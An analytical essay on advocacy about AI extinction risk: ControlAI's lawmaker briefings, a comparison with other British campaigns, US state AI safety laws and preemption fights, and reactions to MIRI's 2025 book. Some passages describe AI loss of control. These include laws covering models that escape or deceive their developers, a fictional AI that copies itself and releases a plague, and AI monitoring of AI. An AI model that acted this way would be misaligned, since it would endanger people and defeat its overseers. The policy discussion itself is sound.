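By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed. lgonza counts 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who weren't already supporters signed afterwards.

At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would account for about 78 signatories, so roughly 47 must have signed some other way. That number is probably higher, because the 160 meetings included follow-ups and the rate doesn't apply to people who already supported the campaign. If the rate held for the 126 parliamentarians whom García Martínez had briefed by February, only about 61 signed because of a meeting and about 64 signed some other way. Somewhere between a third and a half of the signatories seem to have signed without needing a briefing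 to persuade them.

Some lawmakers signed by email, and others agreed before their meeting had started. lgonza credits constituents' emails with only 5 to 10 signatures. Many of the rest may have come through colleagues. García Martínez recalls that the first supporter was the hardest to win, and that once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing it to other parliamentarians. This makes the briefings look less effective than they would from the headline numbers alone. It also means a text about extinction became safe enough to sign on a colleague's recommendation, which is good news for advocates who state the risk openly.

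The 48.5% also covers only the small minority of lawmakers who agreed to meet. ControlAI's founder, posting as Andrea (2026), writes that the group began with cold outreach to every British lawmaker. That is roughly 1,700 people, counting the devolved legislatures, so only about one in ten took a meeting. The others may have been busy, uninterested or put off by the subject, and the published figures don't show which.

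In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three lawmakers signed after a briefing. The overall rate had risen to 48.5% a year later, so if ControlAI counted both rates in the same way, about six in ten of the lawmakers briefed after May 2025 must have signed. García Martínez attributes the rise partly to early supporters, who made signing look less risky, and partly to outside events. Sexualised deepfakes had led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate, and AI progress had become visible in everyday life. Although ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes by then, this present harm seems to have helped it get a hearing on extinction, which gives some support to the people who would start with such harms.

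García Martínez also wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster, but the campaign gained signatures more slowly after December 2025 than before. It had perhaps 25 in mid-May 2025 and passed 100 in the second week of December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, a gain of about 11 a month. From then until May 2026 it gained about five a month, and in August its homepage still gave the total as "over 125". ControlAI may have been running out of receptive lawmakers. It may also have been spending its time on harder requests, since by February it was making the case for a prohibition.

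### Two debates and a kill switch

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated the threat from superintelligence twice, once specifically on an international moratorium. Peers repeatedly asked ministers about the government's plans, including whether it would consider a prohibition. By May the committee that allots debating time to MPs without a government or opposition post had approved a further debate on advanced AI.

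The most concrete result by then was NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that a cross-party group of MPs proposed on 18 March 2026. Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, a serious weakening of national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, this could be the first time a law defines superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

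NC12 wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. It would help only if the emergency developed slowly enough for a minister to act and the system ran in a British data centre. It is also entirely a security measure. The ban that ControlAI drafted and Sobel introduced in September relies on a security test too. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes its definition, which covers systems that can seriously damage British security by getting round human authorities. ControlAI is candid about extinction risk when it meets lawmakers but uses a security framing when it drafts laws, possibly because lawyers find damage to national security easier to define than a risk of extinction.

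### The United States, Canada and Germany

Andrea reported that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. By August, ControlAI's count of lawmakers had risen to more than 400. Few of the additional lawmakers can have been British, since in June ControlAI still counted just over 150 British parliamentarians among those it had briefed.

In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and aides from more than 90 offices in about nine months. By mid-2026 ControlAI counted over 100 briefings of members and staff. Most American briefings have therefore been with aides, while nine in ten of García Martínez's British briefings were with parliamentarians. Congressional offices rely heavily on aides, so this difference may reflect how Congress works more than its members' views on extinction risk.

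ControlAI asks Americans to support a global prohibition on superintelligence, and it has helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages in favour of one. It declines to back moratoriums on data centres because they don't deal with extinction. A group that led with whatever was popular would probably have backed them.

Candid groups have had their best formal access so far in Canada. One ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months, and a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence followed. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI, MIRI's Malo Bourgon, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. By August, more than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign. If nearly all of them signed after a meeting, that is at most three in ten of the lawmakers it had met, which is closer to Britain's early rate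 than its later one. The Canadian campaign is newer than the British one, and it asks for a prohibition, a much bigger request than the British statement makes.

ControlAI's work in Germany is at an earlier stage, with one employee and one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves, as of April 2026. lgonza takes the Canadian results as a sign that the method works outside Britain. Those results show that one person can get many meetings there, but the German results are too few to show whether meetings lead to signatures.

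Volunteers have also begun copying the method. *Cheat Sheet*, a one-page guide for people meeting American legislators, condenses García Martínez's advice, including to accept a coffee if a politician offers one.

### A comparison with eight other British campaigns

lgonza and a co-author asked whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a lot. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, which they chose for variety in method, size and political setting. All eight were well known and relatively successful, so the standard was fairly high. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which counts some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI commented on the draft and supplied part of the data. The authors disclosed all of this and published their work in parts so that others could criticise it.

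The table uses lgonza's figures. The last column divides recruits by time, using the peak for the Conservative Environment Network.

| Campaign | Recruits | Period | Staff working on lawmakers | Recruits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | 94 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 |
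| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 signatories | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 17 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Not comparable |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Not comparable |
| Results UK (international development) | over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 | 9 |
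| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited about 31 parliamentarians a year for each person working to recruit them, which puts it second to the Big Ask and slightly ahead of the People's Pledge. It also started with fewer advantages, since it had no contacts in Parliament and most politicians had never heard of its subject. Labour insiders ran the People's Pledge, Boris Johnson signed it within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency.

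ControlAI's result looks less impressive when only MPs are counted. Its total includes peers and devolved legislators, whereas the People's Pledge counted only MPs. ControlAI had about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour's 192 MPs over five and a half years also come to 35 a year, and the People's Pledge managed 87. lgonza counts ControlAI's recruits from December 2024, but García Martínez says that ControlAI began asking parliamentarians to support the statement in September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's overall rate from 94 recruits a year to about 75.

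lgonza also calculates that ControlAI signed up 8.9% of all parliamentarians, against 6.8% of councillors for the Palestine pledge. But 125 is 8.9% of about 1,400, which is roughly the size of the Commons and Lords without the devolved legislatures. The 93 Westminster signatories alone make up 6.6%. ControlAI's advantage in efficiency over Zero Hour is uncertain too, because Zero Hour's one or two staff recruited between 22 and 45 parliamentarians each per year.

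Matching an established climate campaign on such an unfamiliar subject is still a strong result. But none of the eight campaigns was about AI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of candor from that of sending three persistent people to Parliament. Separating them would require a comparison with a similar team that briefed the same legislators about AI and cyberattacks without mentioning extinction.

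The two campaigns that lgonza credits with changing Britain's laws or constitution also had much more public support than ControlAI. The Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations before the Climate Change Act passed in 2008. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026.

### Backbenchers and ministers

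ControlAI has had far less contact with ministers. lgonza went through official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies. For ControlAI the figure was about one. At the technology department, the lead department on AI, industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 lgonza counts for all non-industry groups together. (lgonza also gives a ratio of 8.7 to 1 over 350 meetings, which would mean about 36 non-industry meetings, so the smaller numbers are approximate.)

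The comparison isn't like for like, as lgonza acknowledges. More than 50 organisations shared the industry's 530 meetings, so the average was at most about ten each. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, and Britain doesn't publish records of meetings held by MPs or ministers' special advisers. ControlAI's staff did brief the prime minister's office and present a full draft bill there, according to the British version of its *Campaign Statement*.

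Even so, the pattern fits one prediction made by advocates of moderation, that candid groups would meet sympathetic backbenchers. They also predicted that moderated groups would meet ministers, which lgonza's data can't confirm because they don't separate those groups from other non-industry ones. But campaigners, academics and charities together had only a few dozen meetings at the technology department in 15 months, so no group outside industry can have had much access there, whatever message it led with. Money and commercial importance probably explain more of the gap in access than mentioning extinction does.

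### What a signature proves

The most detailed objection came from a reader of Alfour's essay in early 2026, when the campaign had 112 supporters. The reader counted 35 MPs among them and looked up five at random. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing on AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate. The reader doubted that any MP would rank an AI takeover among their top five issues. The reader was also unimpressed by the Lords debates, since the House has little power and, by the reader's estimate, debates five to ten subjects every working day.

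The same critic found one of the few direct comparisons with a near-term framing. 33 MPs had signed a motion, dated 3 February 2026, about chatbots that harm children, almost as many as had signed ControlAI's statement after more than a year. MPs risk very little by signing such a motion, and lgonza would rate ControlAI's request as harder. But the motion also called for the government to restrict a product, while ControlAI's statement calls for it to keep a promise. The two totals suggest that extinction need not put off more MPs than children's safety does, although ControlAI had to work much harder for its signatures.

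Alfour replied that the essay wasn't an evaluation of ControlAI's impact. He said experts had told the group that politicians couldn't hear about extinction and superintelligence, and that the signatures proved them wrong. He also pointed to more than 150 briefings and the debates in the Lords. The critic answered that Alfour had gone well beyond this by accusing people in other kinds of AI safety work of avoiding the issue, and that this accusation required proof that ControlAI's method worked better. Alfour is right about what experts had predicted, but nothing so far shows that the method works better than the alternatives, as the critic pointed out.

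Supporters can also have quite different goals from the people who briefed them. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of the threat, with guardrails, and also "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". ControlAI's plan doesn't include such investment, which could work against the plan depending on what the money was spent on.

In reply to another reader, Alfour described the goal as a series of public political actions, each harder and more important than the last. The September letter to the prime minister was such a step because it asked for a ban, which the original statement had not. Stan reports that more than 70 people signed the letter, ranging from Labour's John McDonnell to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. Some may have been new supporters,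 but support plainly didn't collapse when the request grew. The letter, too, called superintelligence a "national and international security threat".

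## What groups leading with security or present harms achieved in legislatures

None of ControlAI's proposals had become law by the autumn of 2026. Groups that lead with security or present harms have done better, at least in the United States. They helped three states pass laws on the most capable AI models, then helped stop Congress from overriding those laws. But they lost their most ambitious bill, California's SB 1047, and advocates still argue about whether its drafters should have talked openly about extinction.

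### The groups and their access

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at 15, to campaign on harms such as unreliable algorithms in criminal justice. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that friends had tried to reason with her about more powerful AI without much success. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out during her first year at university. Encode now warns on its homepage that AI can "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control". That warning doesn't use the word "extinction", but it openly mentions losing control of AI.

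Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) started in late 2023 under Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists current harms, national security and "emerging risks" as its subjects. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, puts ARI's lobbying spending at $2.81 million and places the group between industry and advocates who warn of existential risk.

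The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the organisation that published the 2023 extinction statement, so its concern about extinction risk was public from the start. Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, starts from present harms. Its *Generative Influence* (2026) begins with suicides linked to chatbots, discrimination and lost jobs, then calls AI "a potentially extinction-inducing technology" almost in passing.

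Encode lists ten staff, about as many as ControlAI. Encode and ARI describe their results mainly as laws and coalitions, whereas ControlAI counts meetings and signatures, so we can't fairly compare how much access each has gained. But in California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill and join the negotiations over its wording, and Encode did this for both SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. ControlAI's briefings seldom provide this kind of access.

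ARI has also hired former Senate staff. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. ProPublica also lists Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin. Former colleagues would probably meet them whatever their message, so it is hard to attribute ARI's access to its choice of words.

Some groups have advised officials without campaigning. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose models and testified before the European Parliament. MIRI and ControlAI have testified in Canada, but advising a regulator on a code gives more direct influence over its wording than testifying does.

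Industry still has far more access than any of these groups. Public Citizen counted 91 AI lobbyists for the US Chamber of Commerce in 2025, 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta, and found that the 30 largest lobbying operations all belonged to companies or their trade associations. In August 2026 the White House showed a handful of technology companies the outline of its voluntary framework for AI security. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology were not included, despite their moderate message. They then led a public letter from more than two dozen advocates asking to see the details (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

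### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill presented the danger mainly as one of security, in that AI could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. Such crimes include some ways of losing control of AI, but the bill never mentioned extinction.

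The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (later renamed Encode) sponsored the bill. So a bill framed around security had at least one sponsor closely tied to an open warning about extinction.

SB 1047 would have applied to developers of the largest and most expensive models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to turn off their models, which the press called a "kill switch". Companies that supplied the computing power for training would have had duties too.

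Legislators weakened SB 1047 as it advanced. An early version would have created a new Frontier Model Division to enforce the rules. Legislators replaced the division with a board inside an existing government agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote that most of what remained came down to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

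OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed even this version. OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Venture capitalists lobbied against it too, and Revanur remembers an "absolute firestorm" on Twitter. She thinks the word "liability" was itself politically toxic, although the bill didn't really propose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. On the other side, Encode helped gather letters of support from labour unions and Hollywood actors, and Elon Musk tweeted about the bill. The legislature passed it in August 2024.

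Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered models based on the cost and computing power of their training, regardless of how people would use them. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. Michigan Public (2024) also stressed his concern about burdening California's companies competing in a global race.

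Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with the view that there was no problem to solve. He still rejected the bill about catastrophe, while noting that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. This is some of the best evidence that narrower concerns get through a legislature more easily.

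### Would naming extinction have helped?

Soares recalls urging the drafters to state the extinction risk openly, even if that made the bill less likely to pass. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that this advice had been "dead wrong". The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if the drafters had watered it down a little more.

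In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares draws the opposite conclusion. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance, who said it would entrench the established technology companies. Neither man was disputing a danger of extinction. Soares thinks that politicians saw bills like SB 1047 as ordinary attempts to regulate a young industry and had never heard the real message. He admits that he and his friend could each interpret the veto of SB 1047 to fit what they already believed.

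Newsom's veto message gives Soares some support. Newsom objects that the bill ignores how people use a model. That objection makes more sense for worries about sensitive data or high-stakes decisions than for the worry that nobody will be able to control the most capable models, because those tend to be the most expensive to train. Newsom doesn't discuss loss of control. But a veto message is a public justification, and a governor who had given in to lobbying would be unlikely to admit it there.

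Shlegeris, the safety researcher who disputed other parts of Soares's essay, thought that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have considered it a step in the right direction. He couldn't see which opponents would have switched to supporting it. The AI companies and investors certainly wouldn't have, and he suspected that they had persuaded Newsom. He also doubted that the drafters lacked courage, since the ones he knew were happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no such constraints.

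Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that cited the warnings of scientists and industry leaders and had rules that dealt with extinction directly, not the same bill with a mention of extinction and a few extra restrictions. He had no firm view on whether his version would have passed, and warned that hindsight bias might be distorting his memory of his own advice. But he pointed out that the real bill had failed, so a different one might have had a better chance, even if its odds had looked worse beforehand.

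That argument treats the veto as a total loss, and it probably wasn't. SB 1047 had to get through the legislature before Newsom could veto it, and Revanur thinks this made the next bill much easier to pass. A more explicit bill that died in committee might not have had the same effect. (It might also have taught more people about extinction, which was what Soares cared about most.)

One reader of the essay thought the bill's stated purpose was nearly irrelevant, because any sensible politician knows that laws often have effects their supporters didn't intend, or even denied would happen. Another agreed that a stronger and clearer bill would have been politically impossible, but thought introducing no bill would have been better than what happened.

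The friend who helped draft SB 1047 later moved slightly towards Soares's view. The MIRI book got better endorsements than the friend had expected from respectable people. But the friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, since candor that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to study the question. They recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and Wiener based SB 53 on those ideas. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

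SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on the safety of their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and the negotiators also gave up mandatory outside audits, which Revanur considers central to the original version of SB 53. Encode kept a provision covering models that companies use internally but haven't released, which industry lobbyists wanted removed. This was a valuable win for people worried about losing control of AI, because a company's most capable model may be unreleased.

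The two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. They had the same author, some of the same supporters and the same governor, and both referred to catastrophe without mentioning extinction. SB 53, which required less of companies, became law. It also describes the danger more plainly than SB 1047 did, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. That suggests how much a bill required mattered more than how alarming its text was. But the political climate had changed too. Revanur accepts that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had already made Sacramento anxious by the time SB 53 arrived, and that its passage "wasn't an against-all-odds victory".

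New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, went through a similar process, and both houses passed it on 12 June 2025. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said it was meant to protect against catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and large-scale automated crime. Supporters also compared the bill to the rules that legislators had failed to write for social media, an argument that people who have never thought about superintelligence can easily accept.

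The version that passed in June would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and created a state office to oversee the law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

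State AI safety laws have so far become stronger, although the weak first ones could have limited what later states required. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law and the first to require annual audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, including the audits, although it had opposed audits while California was debating SB 53. By September Newsom had also signed California's SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

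Revanur sees a second-mover advantage in this, because governors feel safer signing a law after another governor has signed a similar one and received credit for it. That is plausible, but Anthropic had also announced Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities, before Illinois acted. Nobody can say how much of the progress came from patient, step-by-step work rather than frightening news.

### What the laws would do about a loss of control

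The three state laws partly contradict the worry of Soares and others that moderate campaigns win laws that leave the main danger untouched. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that Illinois counts mass casualties or property damage from a model "escaping its developer's control" as a catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the Illinois definitions closely follow those in California and New York. California's SB 53 also requires a company to report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

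The table covers these laws, the vetoed bill and two federal measures that Encode also counts among its successes.

| Measure | Provisions that bear on a loss of control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plans, liability and the ability to shut down a model | Shutdown applied only to models the developer still controlled |
| SB 53 (California) | Published frameworks, incident reports, coverage of internal use, whistleblower protection | No compulsory audits, and no power to stop a model |
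| RAISE Act (New York) | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, a state office | No power to stop a model |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same core duties, plus annual audits | Auditors check companies against the companies' own standards |
| SB 813 (California) | Independent assessment of new frontier models | No shutdown requirement |
| Nuclear provision in the 2025 defence act | The president must take positive action before any nuclear launch | Covers one weapon |
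| TAKE IT DOWN Act | None | Concerns intimate images, including deepfakes |

These laws would help officials learn that a company was losing control of a model, but would do very little to make the company stop. A developer could publish a plan for building superintelligence, follow it, report every incident on time and stay within the law in all three states.

That limit follows partly from Encode's method. Revanur describes finding something a couple of AI companies already do voluntarily and making it compulsory for the whole industry. This reduces opposition, but the law then starts from what those companies were already willing to do. She admits that many developers had safety plans before SB 53. She thinks the bigger gain is that states now have offices that could act quickly if Congress doesn't, provided they can hire experts and keep sensitive information secure. Advocates who expect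 to need those offices will value the laws much more than those who expect superintelligence within two or three years.

At the federal level, the worry about moderation looks better founded. ARI calls the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, the most significant federal AI safety law. ARI brought together more than two dozen child safety and technology groups in support of the act and organised hundreds of calls from voters. The act criminalises publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, which may well protect many people but does not affect whether AI escapes human control.

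### Attempts to override the state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a clause in a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. According to *Advocacy with an Impact*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group gathered 25,000 signatures against the ban and organised a letter from 260 state lawmakers of both parties. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. ARI believes the ban would probably have passed without the group and its allies. That claim is hard to check and ARI has an interest in making it, but the lopsided vote doesn't rule it out.

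Supporters of an override tried again with a defence bill later that year and failed again, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then issued an executive order against state regulation. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were passing more AI laws than before.

Near-term framing helped extinction policy most clearly in these fights. Encode and ARI worked with conservatives worried about families, mothers whose children had died after using AI companions, and singers and actors who wanted to stop companies from copying their voices. All of them had reason to protect state laws, whether or not they agreed about superintelligence. By defending rules on chatbots and voice cloning, they also helped protect SB 53. Revanur says it is much easier to unite such people against a common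 enemy than behind a proposal, so this success may be weak evidence that they could pass a strong federal law.

The next attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It offered federal rules for frontier developers in return for a three-year override of state laws on AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the override could cover all three state laws on frontier developers. Within two weeks, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) wrote to Congress asking it to remove the override (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026).

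The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The following month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which requires safety frameworks and independent assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

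In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws, but would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, a power that none of the three state laws gives officials. LaCasse cites people familiar with the talks who said the bill came about largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. If they are right, an open warning about extinction helped start the negotiations over the strongest of these federal proposals.

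The negotiators were Klobuchar, Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Cruz's involvement is striking given his earlier statements about regulation. The three couldn't agree on a text, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

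## How MIRI's 2025 book and campaign were received

MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which none of the laws that Encode and its allies helped to pass would do. It took this request to the general public in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is the book's thesis, and they insist that they are "not exaggerating for effect", in a passage that MIRI quoted to donors that December. Few advocates have so publicly risked their credibility on the strongest form of the warning.

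### A bestseller with a blunt title

MIRI had spoken bluntly to a large audience before its 2025 book. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) describes 18 months of work on the book, mostly out of public view, before the American edition came out on 16 September 2025. MIRI asked supporters to post reviews, start reading groups and buy early, because pre-orders and first-week sales count together towards the bestseller lists. The authors published answers to objections and a draft treaty in a long online supplement.

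The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. According to thezvi's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book also reached second place in Apple's British nonfiction chart, and early readers' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, though people who buy a book with that title are probably not typical readers. The New Yorker, The Guardian and Audible all put it among the best books of 2025. Its authors gave interviews to CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, and MIRI (2025) lists admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned.

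So the title didn't keep the authors out of the mainstream media, and may well have helped them get in. But sales and airtime measure attention, which a frightening claim can attract even from people who think it is ridiculous. The endorsements and reviews are better evidence of credibility.

### What the endorsers agreed to

Three months before the book's publication, MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* collected the first statements of support. The post's writer had assumed that many people found the extinction threat credible but that far fewer would say so in public, especially by endorsing a book with that title. Ben Bernanke's support was particularly surprising because MIRI had no connection to him. More endorsements had arrived by September, and the endorsers vary a lot in how much of the argument they accept.

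| Endorser | Background | What the statement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal | Barack Obama's senior nuclear security adviser | The case that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone |
| Fiona Hill | Former senior director at the White House National Security Council | Stepping back from "self-annihilation" |
| R.P. Eddy | Former National Security Council director | The danger is real and the public should demand guardrails |
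| Emma Sky | Former political adviser to the US commander in Iraq | The authors are credible and the world needs caution |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security | The issue demands attention, even from readers who reject the predictions |
| Jack Shanahan | Retired general, first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Precautions, though he doubts that AI will cause extinction |
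| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chairman of the Federal Reserve | The book explains clearly what existential risks AI could pose |
| George Church | Geneticist | People can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing everyone |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist | The scenario is thought-provoking and worth exploring |

Only Wolfsthal comes close to endorsing the certainty in the book's title. Bengio's statement is cautious for someone who had signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction two years earlier.

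Shanahan's statement is the most useful one for judging credibility because he endorsed the book while doubting its main claim. An endorser who already shares the authors' fears reveals little about how a blunt message affects anyone else. Shanahan wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, allowed that this might be a failure of imagination, and said that the authors' proposals for global safeguards deserved serious consideration. People in Washington told MIRI they were surprised that he had contributed at all.

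The supplement reprints Shanahan's doubts in full but shortens Spaulding's statement. The version on Soares's page about candor ends after the sentence saying that the issue demands attention, omitting her remark that readers needn't agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions to find it fascinating. Publishers routinely shorten praise like this, but it is a little awkward on a page that argues against selective messaging.

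Publishers also don't print refusals, so a page of thirty endorsements looks the same whether the authors asked forty people or four hundred. This selection effect makes any collection of praise a poor guide to opinion. The national security professionals are a partial exception, because nearly all of the few the authors approached gave a statement. There is no such count for politicians, who tend to offer praise privately but not publicly.

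All six security endorsers in the table had left the posts that gave their endorsements weight. They still had reputations to protect, but no voters or superiors to answer to. This fits Soares's belief that officials take extinction risk more seriously than they admit. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people who privately praise a book to its author are being polite.

### Objections to the certainty

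MIRI called journalists' reactions to the book "polarized", with some recommending it to everyone and others dismissing it. The most detailed criticism came from people who already took AI risk seriously, and it mostly concerned how sure the authors were.

Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare, a national security publication, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The questions are how hard it is to align a superintelligence (to give it goals that are safe for people), whether a misaligned one could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds it. On the first, the book relies on an analogy with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but left them craving ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, test the results and make changes. On the second, Kraus argues that companies could guard their models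 and laboratories better and use cheap AI systems to watch the powerful ones.

The third objection is to the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a plague. Sable's developers do no serious safety testing, no country has meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus found this implausible, and three state safety laws passed since the book went to press support that criticism. The review calls Yudkowsky's earlier remark that a New York Times journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI premature. It objects to the number, not to raising the subject, and it warns sceptics against declaring victory because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

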